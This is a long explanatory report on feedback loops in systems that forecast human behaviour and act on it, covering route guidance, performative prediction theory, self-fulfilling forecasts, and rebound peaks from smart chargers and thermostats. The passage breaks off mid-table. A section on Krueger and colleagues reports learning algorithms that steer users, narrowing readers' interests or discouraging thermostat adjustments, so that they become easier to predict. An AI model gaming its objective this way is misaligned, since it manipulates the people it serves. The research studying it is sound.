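# Unintended side effects of automated control systems that act on predictions of human behaviour

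## Control systems that predict people and act on the prediction

Many automated control systems predict what people will do and act on the prediction. A navigation app estimates how busy each road will be and picks a route for each driver. A smart charger estimates when an electric car's owner will next drive and charges the car before then, during the hours when electricity is cheap. Some thermostats, clinic booking systems and traffic signals similarly use past behaviour to predict what people will do, and adjust the heating, appointments or green lights accordingly.

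The operator is the organisation that runs such a system and chooses its target, which is the quantity the system is meant to improve, such as average trip time or the cost of a night's electricity. The people served are those whose behaviour the system predicts and whose service it controls. The operator of a navigation app is usually a company, and the operator of a traffic signal is usually a city. The people served do not normally choose the target in either case.

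### The loop in six steps

The work of these systems runs in a circle. With a navigation app it goes like this:

1. Record behaviour. Phones in moving cars report position and speed.
2. Forecast it. Software estimates from these records how long each road will take over the next half hour or so.
3. Optimise against the forecast. The software compares the possible routes and finds the one that scores best on the target, taking the forecast as given.
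4. Act. The app sends the route to the driver.
5. People respond. Some drivers follow the route and some ignore it, while others leave later or take the train.
6. The response becomes new data. Phones record the new speeds, and the next forecast starts from them.

The steps form a feedback loop because the system's action changes the behaviour or data from which the system computes its next action.

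Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, traced a similar path through systems that grant loans, admit students or recommend news. They checked it against 24 earlier papers and concluded that the decision at the end can feed back into almost every stage before it. The decision can change who comes to the system next, what those people are like, what measurements of them show, what happens to them, and which cases enter the training data. For example, a voice assistant that works badly for non-native speakers may drive them away, so the model then receives speech only from native speakers.

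Engineers build feedback into machines on purpose. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees only because it keeps measuring the result of its own heating. Pagan and colleagues note that a system with feedback can behave better than the same system without it. Feedback causes problems when it exists but the designers have not accounted for it.

Outsiders can rarely observe the whole feedback loop. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) describe the loop for recommender systems, software that suggests products, videos or routes. They complain that the available data typically show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended to them beforehand. In terms of the six steps, researchers see the response but have to guess the action that prompted it. They also don't know how often platforms retrain their models.

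### Forecasting the weather and forecasting people

Predictions about people can change what people do. A weather forecast does not change the weather, so a meteorologist can make one without considering how readers will respond. The encyclopedia entry *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton on this difference: predictions of the return of Halley's comet "do not influence its orbit", whereas in his parable of a bank, the rumour of insolvency helped to make the bank fail.

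The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting by theory and statistics alone was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that altered the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction* and give traffic as an example of a forecast that defeats itself. When a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and traffic there increases.

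Predictions about nature, like predictions about society, can change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that climate forecasts shape policies, which in turn affect later weather. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues more generally that this depends on whether agents react to the prediction, whichever science it comes from. If astronomers predict that an asteroid will hit the Earth, their prediction will fail if an engineer believes it and invents a way to stop the asteroid.

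In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change events, from private ones, which cannot. But an automated control system acts on its forecast, so the forecast can change events even if it stays private and no driver or householder ever sees it. A smart charger, for example, can shift load even if its owner knows and believes nothing about tomorrow's electricity price. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction whose use changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says this occurs wherever a model's prediction concerns people. That is slightly too broad, since a forecast that nobody uses changes nothing, but it holds for any system that completes step four.

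Perdomo also observes that influence is the reason for predicting people. Doctors predict disease in order to prevent it. An operator who forecasts a traffic jam also hopes to prevent it, which would make the forecast wrong, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether the system works.

### Open-loop and closed-loop forecasts

A forecast is closed-loop if it includes the effect of the actions the system will take based on it, and open-loop if it leaves that effect out. These terms describe only the forecast, so a system with feedback in the engineering sense can still make open-loop forecasts. For example, an app that measures road speeds every minute has such feedback, but each of its forecasts is open-loop if the software computes it as though no driver would act on it.

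Traffic engineers have worked on this for decades. Bottom (2000), in *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls guidance consistent when the forecast behind it still holds after drivers react to the guidance. To check this, software turns a traffic forecast into messages, predicts which routes drivers will choose on receiving them, calculates the resulting traffic, and compares it with the original forecast.

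The extra work does not always improve the guidance much. Bottom cites simulations in which simple guidance without a forecast performed as well as predictive guidance, or nearly so, on certain road networks. Predictive guidance also needs a lot of data processing, and errors in the model of drivers' behaviour can spoil it. An open-loop forecast is therefore a reasonable shortcut in some places, though not in all.

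### Two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning and can choose between a main road and a back road. With N cars on the main road and M cars on the back road, the trip takes

- main road: 20 + N/50 minutes
- back road: 30 + M/20 minutes

The first number in each formula is the travel time on an empty road. The second part is the delay from congestion. Each extra car adds 1.2 seconds to everyone's trip on the main road and 3 seconds on the back road, which is narrower and fills up faster. The formulas are linear to keep the arithmetic simple, but delay on real roads usually climbs steeply near capacity.

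At first everyone takes the main road. The trip takes 20 + 1,000/50 = 40 minutes, while the empty back road would take 30. An app with an open-loop forecast predicts that the back road will be ten minutes faster and sends all 1,000 drivers there. Their trip then takes 30 + 1,000/20 = 80 minutes, twice as long as before.

| Cars sent to the back road | Main road (minutes) | Back road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
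| 0 | 40 | 30 (empty) |
| 100 | 38 | 35 |
| 200 | 36 | 40 |
| 500 | 30 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 20 (empty) | 80 |

The 30-minute estimate was correct for the empty road, but it became wrong because the app acted on it. A closed-loop forecast would have predicted 80 minutes for the same plan, and the operator would have rejected it and chosen a more modest one, such as sending 100 cars. The split that drivers settle into by themselves is different from the split that gives the lowest total travel time.

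The size of the error depends on how many people follow the advice. If only 20 of the 1,000 drivers use the app, the back road takes 31 minutes against a forecast of 30. An operator could run a pilot at that scale and see excellent results without learning what happens when all 1,000 drivers use it. Pedreschi and colleagues make the general point that navigation services can give directions that suit each driver individually but still cause chaos when too many cars end up on the same roads.

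### Side effects, bystanders and time

The two roads, like power grids and clinics, are shared infrastructure, meaning facilities of limited capacity where one person's use affects another's. Because capacity is limited, many individually harmless responses can add up to a queue or an overloaded transformer.

A side effect is a change that the system causes but that its target neither requires nor measures. Whether a change is a side effect therefore depends on the target. If the app's operator counts users' actual trip times, the 80-minute trip is a failure that the operator will see. If the operator counts only the minutes saved according to the forecast, the same delay is a side effect. Noise outside a school on the back road is a side effect under either target. Some side effects are welcome, such as quieter mornings for households along the main road.

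Those households are bystanders, people whom the system affects although they do not use it. The same is true of a farmer on the back road who has never installed the app and now cannot get a tractor out of the gate. Economists call these effects externalities. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of people downstream of a polluting factory, who may not even know that it harms them. Bystanders rarely appear in an operator's records, and they cannot show displeasure by leaving the service because they do not use it.

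Side effects also differ in how long they take to appear. Short-term effects take minutes to weeks, as drivers change their route, then their departure time, then perhaps their day of travel. Bottom separates effects within a single day from those that build up from day to day as drivers learn from earlier trips, and analyses only the first kind. Long-term effects take months or years. A family may move further out because the app makes the commute bearable, and another may buy a second car. By then rents, fuel prices and jobs will also have changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the new traffic the app caused. The new traffic enters the forecasting model as ordinary demand.

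### Where the loop goes wrong

On the two roads, the harm occurs at step five, where the forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Elsewhere, the devices themselves synchronise. Thousands of car chargers that receive the same price signal may all switch on at the start of the same cheap hour, without any driver responding to anything, and create a new peak in the local transformer's load at a time when demand used to be low.

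Late data can also cause errors. A traffic system that works from speeds measured 15 minutes ago may steer drivers away from a jam that has already cleared and onto a road that has since filled up. Even current, accurate records can mislead if they cover only demand that was met. A booking system records which patients got an appointment, but usually not those who found no free slot and gave up. Pagan and colleagues note that lenders have the same problem, since they learn about repayment only from people who received a loan.

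Finally, the target can omit something that people value. A commuter may prefer a journey of 40 minutes every day to one that averages 35 and sometimes takes an hour. If the operator measures only the average, a change from the first journey to the second will count as an improvement, even though the commuter is worse off.

### Decisions treated as separate and one-off

Competent designers overlook these effects partly because of how they frame the calculation at step three. The modeller specifies the decision to make, an objective that scores each possible decision, and constraints that rule some out. The software then searches for the decision with the best score. The modeller treats everything outside the decision as a fixed number or leaves it out. Laufer and colleagues argue that the decision boundary, the choice of what counts as part of the decision, deserves as much scrutiny as the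 objective.

A transit authority that sets road tolls and decides how many lanes to reserve for carpools can go wrong by making the two decisions separately. It could fix the number of reserved lanes first and then work out the toll. But the toll changes how many cars use the road, which changes how much good a reserved lane does, and the number of reserved lanes changes how many people share a car, which changes the toll revenue. Each calculation treats as constant something that the other decision changes. Authorities may divide a problem this way because the full set of decisions may be too large to solve at once, and doing so causes little harm where the parts barely affect each other.

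The navigation app divides its problem even more finely, into 1,000 route requests. For any one request, the answer "take the back road, 30 minutes" is right to within three seconds, so an engineer who checks requests one at a time will find no error. The forecast savings for that morning add up to 10,000 minutes, but the drivers actually lost a total of 40,000 minutes.

Laufer and colleagues warn that a decision that is optimal once can be harmful when repeated. Their example is PredPol, commercial software that used past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Officers discover crime where they patrol, the discoveries enter the records, and the next recommendation sends officers back to the same streets. Pedreschi and colleagues summarise a simulation of this process by Ensign and colleagues, in which the distribution of crime eventually became unrealistic compared with the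 historical data. The simulation shows that repetition is enough to produce this distortion without any change in how much crime people commit, but it does not measure what happened in any city that bought the software.

Neither the toll example nor the policing case shows how often real operators draw the boundary too tightly. Laufer and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with illustrations, and they accept that some consequences are impossible to foresee. They add that a model's mathematics cannot show whether its designers left something out carelessly or on purpose, and that finding out requires evidence about the designers.

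An operator cannot always widen the boundary either. The transit authority controls both tolls and lanes, so it could solve for them together. But when a city times the signals and several private firms choose the routes, each has to take the others' decisions as given, even though its own decisions will change them.

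## Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

The app on the two roads went wrong because its forecast left out the drivers' response. One remedy is to publish a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Morgenstern doubted in 1928 that economists could produce one. In 1954, separate papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon showed that such a forecast exists under a fairly mild condition.

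### The fixed-point argument

Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (the underdog effect). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise the argument that the two papers share. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. A response function R gives the outcome that each forecast brings about, so y = R(ŷ). The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes ŷ a fixed point of R.

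A fixed point must exist if R is continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so without a jump, the outcome and forecast must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. For a single quantity, this follows from the intermediate value theorem, and the general case uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

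To apply the argument to the two roads, suppose the app publishes a forecast only for the back road, and the number of drivers who choose that road falls evenly from 1,000 when the forecast is 30 minutes to none when it is 80. The trip on the back road then takes 110 minutes minus the forecast. A forecast of 30 minutes produces an 80-minute trip, a forecast of 80 produces a 30-minute trip, and only a forecast of 55 comes true. With that forecast, 500 drivers take 55 minutes on the back road and the other 500 take 30 minutes on the main road, so the average trip is 42.5 minutes, compared with 40 before the app existed. Real drivers would compare the two roads more carefully, but the example shows that a forecast can be exactly right and still leave people worse off than no forecast.

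The 1954 proofs also do not show how to find the correct forecast. A forecaster who knew R could calculate it, but R describes how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published yet.

### Perdomo's reply

Perdomo returned to the question in 2025 and proved that a forecaster can always find valid forecasts with a reasonable amount of data and computing, however people respond. By "valid" he means calibrated: among all the cases with a forecast of 70%, the event happens in 70%. He also asks for this within groups, such as older patients or weekday trips. In symbols, the condition is

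|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ a small tolerance, for every test c.

Here x is what the forecaster knows about the case, p is the forecast, y is the outcome and E is the average over cases. Each test c selects some of the cases or gives them different weights. If the only test weights every case equally, the condition is the same as the one from 1954, which requires forecasts and outcomes to agree on average.

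In each round of the method, the forecaster issues a forecast, observes the outcome and corrects the forecasting rule. The algorithm used for the corrections keeps accumulated errors small even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. At the end, the forecaster keeps every version of the rule and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it.

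The forecaster needs to choose at random between forecasts because a small change in a forecast can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster chooses at random between 0.5 and a value just above it, the event happens about 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% after the second. The average of these rates matches the average forecast.

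Calibration guarantees very little here, though. A forecast that always stays near 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and explains none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster had published 0, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. Publishing 1 would have given the same error.

Perdomo's setting also only partly fits shared infrastructure, because he assumes that an outcome depends only on the facts of the case and the forecast for that case. One public forecast for a whole road fits this assumption, but separate forecasts for 1,000 drivers on the same road do not, because each driver's trip also depends on the forecasts the other drivers receive.

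### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues published *Performative Prediction*. They describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers adjusted during training. The data come from a distribution map, D(θ), rather than from a fixed source as in ordinary machine learning. D(θ) gives the pattern of behaviour and outcomes that appears once the operator starts using model θ.

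Training needs a loss ℓ(z; θ), a score for how badly model θ does on a data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

A stable point is a model that remains the best one for the behaviour it brings about, so an operator who uses it, collects new data and retrains gets the same model again. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is the expected error on the data that result from the model's own use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model, even if another model would have done better on the data its own use would have produced.

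The two points can differ even in simple cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, which can be adapted to households. Suppose one type of household charges its car on 70% of evenings and another type on 30%. The model has one parameter, θ, and forecasts 50% + θ for the first type and 50% − θ for the second. The forecast moves each type's true rate a tenth of θ further from 50%, perhaps because the operator sends evening offers to likely chargers.

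| | θ (percentage points) | Forecast, first type | True rate, first type | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 22.2 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal point | 25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable forecast is correct, but the optimal forecast has a lower error even though it exaggerates by 2.5 points. This is because the optimal forecast makes the households' behaviour more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

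An operator can check for stability with the data at hand by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the operator would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data that model would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

### When retraining settles down

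Most operators deal with changing behaviour by retraining: they use a model, collect new data, train again and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

- ε is the sensitivity of behaviour. It limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The authors measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if both were piles of earth.
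- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A high γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round cuts the remaining distance by at least half.

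If the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Retraining then converges if raising the forecast by one unit changes the outcome by less than one unit.

In a hypothetical example, a car park operator publishes a forecast of the next morning's arrivals, and a high forecast puts some drivers off. Each day the operator uses the latest outcome as the next forecast, which is the simplest form of retraining. The table compares a weak response from drivers, where arrivals are 150 − 0.5 × forecast, with a strong one, where they are 220 − 1.2 × forecast.

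| Round | Forecast, weak response | Forecast, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 110 |
| 1 | 90 | 88 |
| 2 | 105 | 114.4 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 101.3 | 120.7 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 75.1 |

With the weak response, the error halves each day and the forecast settles at 100. With the strong response, the error grows by a fifth each day, even though the operator started closer to the right answer. By round 13 the formula gives a negative number of cars. If arrivals cannot fall below zero, the forecast ends up alternating between 0 and 220. The correct forecast is still 100 in both cases, and an operator who published it on the first day would have been right from then on. The fixed-point argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but retraining reaches it only when the response is weak enough.

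The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that without this condition, retraining can jump between extremes however weakly people respond. In their example, the loss is a straight line, so the best choice is always at one end of the range. An app that sends every driver to whichever road looks faster has the same flaw, because a one-minute difference moves all 1,000 cars.

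Retraining can also fail to converge when a system acts only on forecasts that reach a threshold. Suppose a clinic phones every patient whose forecast chance of missing an appointment is at least 50%. A patient who attends only when called has no stable forecast. If the forecast is 100%, the clinic calls, the patient attends, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0%. The clinic then doesn't call, the patient misses the next appointment, and the forecast returns to 100%.

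### Making retraining more stable

When people respond strongly to a forecast, the operator can keep old data to help the forecasts settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the car park example with the strong response, averaging the last two outcomes gives forecasts of 110, 88, 101.2, 106.5, 95.4 and 98.9, and the series settles at 100 because high and low errors partly cancel. Averaging would not help if the feedback were +1.2, because all the errors would be on the same side.

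Another option is to penalise large forecasts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes equal to a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus a feedback coefficient times the forecast. In the car park's strong case, the signal is 220 and the coefficient is −1.2. With a penalty δ, each new forecast is the latest outcome divided by 1 + δ, and retraining converges only if the coefficient's size is less than 1 + δ. A penalty of 1 is enough for the car park.

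But the penalty changes the level at which the forecast settles, which in the car park is 68.75, while 137.5 cars actually arrive. An operator who looked only for steady forecasts would think the problem was solved. Hardt shows how to recover the correct value from two rounds of retraining. Without a penalty, the successive forecasts are 110, 88 and 114.4. Dividing the second change by the first gives the feedback coefficient, 26.4 / −22 = −1.2. The signal is then 88 + 1.2 × 110 = 220, and the stable forecast is 220 / 2.2 = 100. This method works even while the forecasts are diverging, but it relies on exact averages and on a response that stays the same from one round to the next.

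### Forecasts that confirm themselves

The car park forecast is self-defeating because predicting high demand keeps some drivers away. The operator can see the error, since fewer cars arrive than forecast. A self-fulfilling forecast is harder to detect because the outcome matches it.

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that a self-fulfilling prediction can produce an error without an error signal. They imagine a police department whose crime-prediction software develops a bug that makes its predicted hotspots essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots. The additional officers record more crime there, and after a month the predictions look accurate. Another captain uses the predictions only to assign difficult shifts, without changing how many officers patrol each area. She sees no match between the predictions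 and recorded crime, and starts looking for the fault. She can detect the problem because her use of the predictions did not affect the crime records.

The example is hypothetical, but King and Mertens also describe a real experiment with a similar structure, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. The researchers randomly picked about 20% of the children in an elementary school and told teachers that a test had shown these children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating such effects.

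A forecast can confirm itself by changing what people do or by changing only how someone records it. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may set harder work, so the pupil learns more, or may mark the same essay more generously. Extra police patrols sent where crime is forecast change the record of crime even if residents behave as before. A smart charger can change what a car's owner does. If it predicts that the car will stay at home in the morning and leaves the battery low, the owner may take the bus, and the charger records a correct prediction.

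A model's measured accuracy can mislead when people act on its forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients are likely to die. Doctors may respond to a high forecast by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which can cause the death and make the model appear more accurate. The other predicts which discharged patients will soon return, and staff follow up those at high risk to keep them well. If the follow-up succeeds, the model looks wrong because its forecast helped prevent the patient's return.

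King and Mertens trace most such errors to what they call a process mistake: treating something as independent of one's own work when the work influences it. They argue that this is more likely when the work is divided between teams. Data scientists hand over a forecast and consider its use the managers' responsibility, while managers treat the forecast as a fact about the world, so neither group thinks it caused the outcome. An operator can detect the effect by comparing cases where it uses the forecast with similar cases where it does not, but not from a record of accuracy alone.

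### Learning about people and steering them

Because behaviour responds to the model, an operator can reduce forecasting error in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning and steering. Learning means fitting the behaviour that already exists. Steering means moving people towards behaviour that the model predicts more easily. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, the performative risk of θ splits into two parts:

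PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on today's data. The part in square brackets is the change in loss caused by the change in behaviour.

In the household example, suppose the operator moves from the stable forecast to the optimal one. The new forecast describes existing behaviour less accurately, with an error of 0.2014 on the old data compared with 0.2006 before. Behaviour then shifts in response to the new forecast and the error falls to 0.2000, so all of the improvement comes from steering behaviour.

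A learning algorithm can improve its predictions by changing the behaviour it predicts, even if nobody intended it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender trained to predict clicks can improve its score by modelling its readers more accurately, but also by narrowing their interests or driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision warning is supposed to make drivers brake, and their braking changes the system's input data.

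Whether an algorithm exploits its influence over what it predicts depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the correct prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, so a model can accept an error now in return for easier predictions later. Models given ordinary training passed the test by predicting zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models then often failed, because this selection favours those that have made their own later predictions easier.

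The researchers got similar results in a simulated news service, where population-based training made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. They also tried moving the models between copies of the environment, so that no model would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation. Because the researchers had designed the simulation to allow drift, the result shows that changing the training method can increase steering, but not how much steering happens on real platforms.

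Operators can create the same kind of selection without special software. A heating company might run several forecasting models for a year, each in its own group of homes, and keep the one with the lowest error. If one model ignores manual changes so often that residents give up adjusting the thermostat, their behaviour becomes very easy to forecast, and the company may keep that model. The engineers would have intended only to find the most accurate forecast.

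Researchers disagree about how to handle this influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes two views distinguished by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. The appraisal view accepts influence where its results are good, while the mitigation view tries to counteract it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because forecasts lose credibility when forecasters choose which outcomes to encourage, and cancelling out every influence means giving up benefits such as the prevented readmissions.

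### How well the assumptions fit real systems

The retraining theorem assumes that people have no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first. Drivers do remember, so someone whom an app sent into a jam on Monday may ignore the same advice on Tuesday. Other versions of the theory, which the survey calls stateful, include memory.

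Hardt's results cover responses that vary over time. If the feedback always stays below a fixed limit, the effect of the first forecast fades, even if conditions never settle. If conditions repeat in a cycle, such as weekdays and weekends, the forecasts also approach a repeating pattern. If conditions vary arbitrarily, there may be no single stable point. The calculation from two rounds then fails too, because a change in arrivals could come from the weather as easily as from the forecast.

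The theorem requires a smooth response, which excludes many ordinary institutions. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. His own result allows for such jumps, but it may need randomised forecasts. Two identical pupils could then receive forecasts on opposite sides of the threshold, and only one would get help.

Hardt's paper is mainly about strong feedback, and its conclusion is more optimistic than the car park example. When only the ranking of the alternatives matters, an operator can reset the overall scale of the predictions after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then approach the ranking given by the stable signal, however strong the positive feedback is. If clicks depend 90% on a platform's own display order and 10% on the quality of the items, repeated retraining eventually ranks by quality,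 though this may be slow. With those proportions, his bound on the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round, so it takes 22 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly retraining, to fall to a tenth of its original size.

This result is more useful for a video site than for a road or a power grid. The operator of a transformer needs to know how many kilowatts to expect, which a ranking of busy hours does not provide. The proof also covers only positive feedback, whereas congestion usually makes feedback negative. The basic result assumes equally strong feedback for every item. If two videos would each get 10 hours of viewing without feedback, but the feedback coefficient is 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, ordinary retraining settles at 20 hours for the first and 50 hours for the second.

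The basic theory assumes a single operator, whose model alone determines how the data shift. If two navigation firms each have a feedback coefficient of −0.6 on the same road, either firm's forecasts would settle with repeated retraining as long as the other's stayed fixed. But if both retrain together on the same traffic, their combined coefficient is −1.2, so the forecasts would not settle.

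## Synchronised electricity demand from chargers and thermostats

Electric cars and heating systems affect each other because they share the local power grid. If many of them switch on at the same time, they can overload the transformers that lower the voltage of the supply before it reaches a street of homes, and the feeders, which are the cables that carry it there.

### Peak load and the coincidence factor

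A transformer heats up as more power passes through it, so its size depends on the highest load it has to carry, in kilowatts (kW), rather than the energy it delivers over a year, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A car that needs 20 kWh can charge at 10 kW for two hours or at 2 kW for ten. Both deliver the same energy by morning, but the slower charge uses a fifth as much of the transformer's capacity.

Peak electricity demand can also grow faster than total demand. *Cost-effective Planning of Decarbonized Power-Gas Infrastructure* (2023) compares scenarios for homes in New England across 20 weather years. With high electrification, annual demand was 41–59% higher than in the reference scenario, but peak demand was 56–158% higher because the peak generally comes in extreme cold.

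Homes on a street rarely reach their own peaks at the same moment, so a grid company can build for much less than the sum of those peaks. Engineers measure this with the coincidence factor:

coincidence factor = peak load of the group / sum of the members' individual peaks.

Suppose four homes each use 1 kW all evening, plus 7 kW for one hour while a car charges. Each home peaks at 8 kW, so the four peaks add up to 32 kW.

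| When the four cars charge | Street's peak (kW) | Coincidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| In four different hours | 11 | 0.34 |
| Two in one hour, two in another | 18 | 0.56 |
| All in the same hour | 32 | 1.00 |

The homes use 44 kWh over four hours in every case. A 15 kW transformer could supply them in the first case but would be overloaded in the other two.

### How devices lose their natural spread

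People normally come home, cook and plug in their cars at slightly different times. A shared price removes this spread because the same hour is cheapest for everyone. Timers also remove it when thousands of owners set them to the minute a cheap tariff begins, and factory defaults do so without owners choosing anything. The result is a rebound peak, a new peak in demand at a time that used to be quiet.

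An air conditioner's thermostat switches the cooling on at an upper temperature limit and off at a lower one. Homes are at different points in this cycle, so their total load stays nearly constant. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) describes what happens if a controller suddenly raises the setting in every home from 20 to 21 degrees. If the limits are 0.75 degrees either side of the setting, they rise to 20.25 and 21.75. Units that are off stay off until their homes reach 21.75 degrees, and units running in homes below 20.25 switch off at once. The load falls sharply, then climbs as many homes reach the new upper limit at around the same time. It can keep swinging until differences between the homes return them to different points in the cycle.

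Blonz et al. (2025) studied a thermostat feature that raises the target temperature for cooling during the expensive hours of a time-of-use tariff, which charges different prices at fixed times of day. The feature reduced the running time of air-conditioning compressors by 88% between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. A response this large can help relieve a peak in demand, but a badly timed signal can also move most of a neighbourhood's cooling load at once.

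*Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) shows the same risk with prices in a simulation of electric heating. When each home heated at the cheapest times, the old morning and evening peaks disappeared, but new ones formed just before them. Each home had planned around the original prices, as if no other home would change its heating. When a controller coordinated the homes, the morning peak fell by 26% and the evening peak by 28%.

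### Morning heating in New York

Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University looked for synchronised heating in records from about 2,200 New York homes with ecobee smart thermostats, whose owners can choose to share their data. The average daily morning peak was 40% higher than in earlier estimates of heating demand, according to a passage from their paper quoted in the trade publication Utility Dive. Rives (2022), in *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds*, instead reports that the homes' average energy use rose 40% around 6:05 a.m., an hour before daylight, but the figure is best read as the gap between the thermostat data and the older estimates.

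Lee and Zhang attribute the peak to automated night-time thermostat settings, which let homes cool overnight and then start reheating them before people wake up. Similar schedules across households are enough to cause this, even if no household responds to prices.

The data come from volunteers, and the comparison is with earlier estimates rather than with the same homes before they had smart thermostats. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the device from the habits of the people who buy one. The finding also mainly concerns the future. Zhang told Utility Dive that he was not claiming the grid already had this problem, since few homes yet had heat pumps, which heat with electricity. If many more homes install them, the morning peak will arrive before solar panels generate power, and gas plants may have to meet it.

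### Chargers on a cheap night tariff

Research on cars has relied mostly on simulations. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), an October preprint, reviews 44 studies of how cars that charge in response to prices affect local grids. Of these, 38 are simulations and six use field experiments or meter data. Almost all the studies report a new peak in demand.

A simulation by Wu and colleagues used a year of smart-meter data from a South Australian feeder with 56 transformers and 2,059 homes. On a flat tariff, where drivers start charging on arrival, demand from a fleet of 1,000 cars peaked at 871 kW. On a time-of-use tariff, with timers set to the start of the cheap period at around 1 a.m., it peaked at 3,688 kW. The peak rose from 0.9 to 3.7 kW per car, although the cars needed the same amount of energy.

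The tariff could still help when only some owners used it. With cars in 80% of homes and a quarter of owners on the tariff, the highest transformer load on the peak day fell from 133% of capacity to 125%, because those owners no longer charged during the evening peak. On average days, though, the spike at the start of the cheap period raised the maximum load. A small trial of the tariff could therefore mislead a utility, just as a small pilot of the app on the two roads could.

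Peak demand also depends on how often people charge and whether they choose the same days. In a Danish simulation by Unterluggauer and colleagues, listed by Hirth, all home charging waited until midnight. The network's peak rose by less than 32%, about the same as without any control, if cars charged only on the days they needed to, but by 183–215% if every car charged daily or all chose the same day. Low prices on one night could lead many drivers to choose the same day. In a Norwegian model by Brockmann and colleagues, drivers who watched prices plugged in on the cheapest nights, and the coincidence factor of 100 cars was 0.46–0.54, compared with 0.20 under a flat price.

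The six field studies test whether real owners behave this way.

| Place | Data and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, Canada | Randomised experiment with 202 car owners, some of whom earned 3.5 cents per kWh for charging off-peak | Off-peak overloads rose 133% and total overloads more than doubled |
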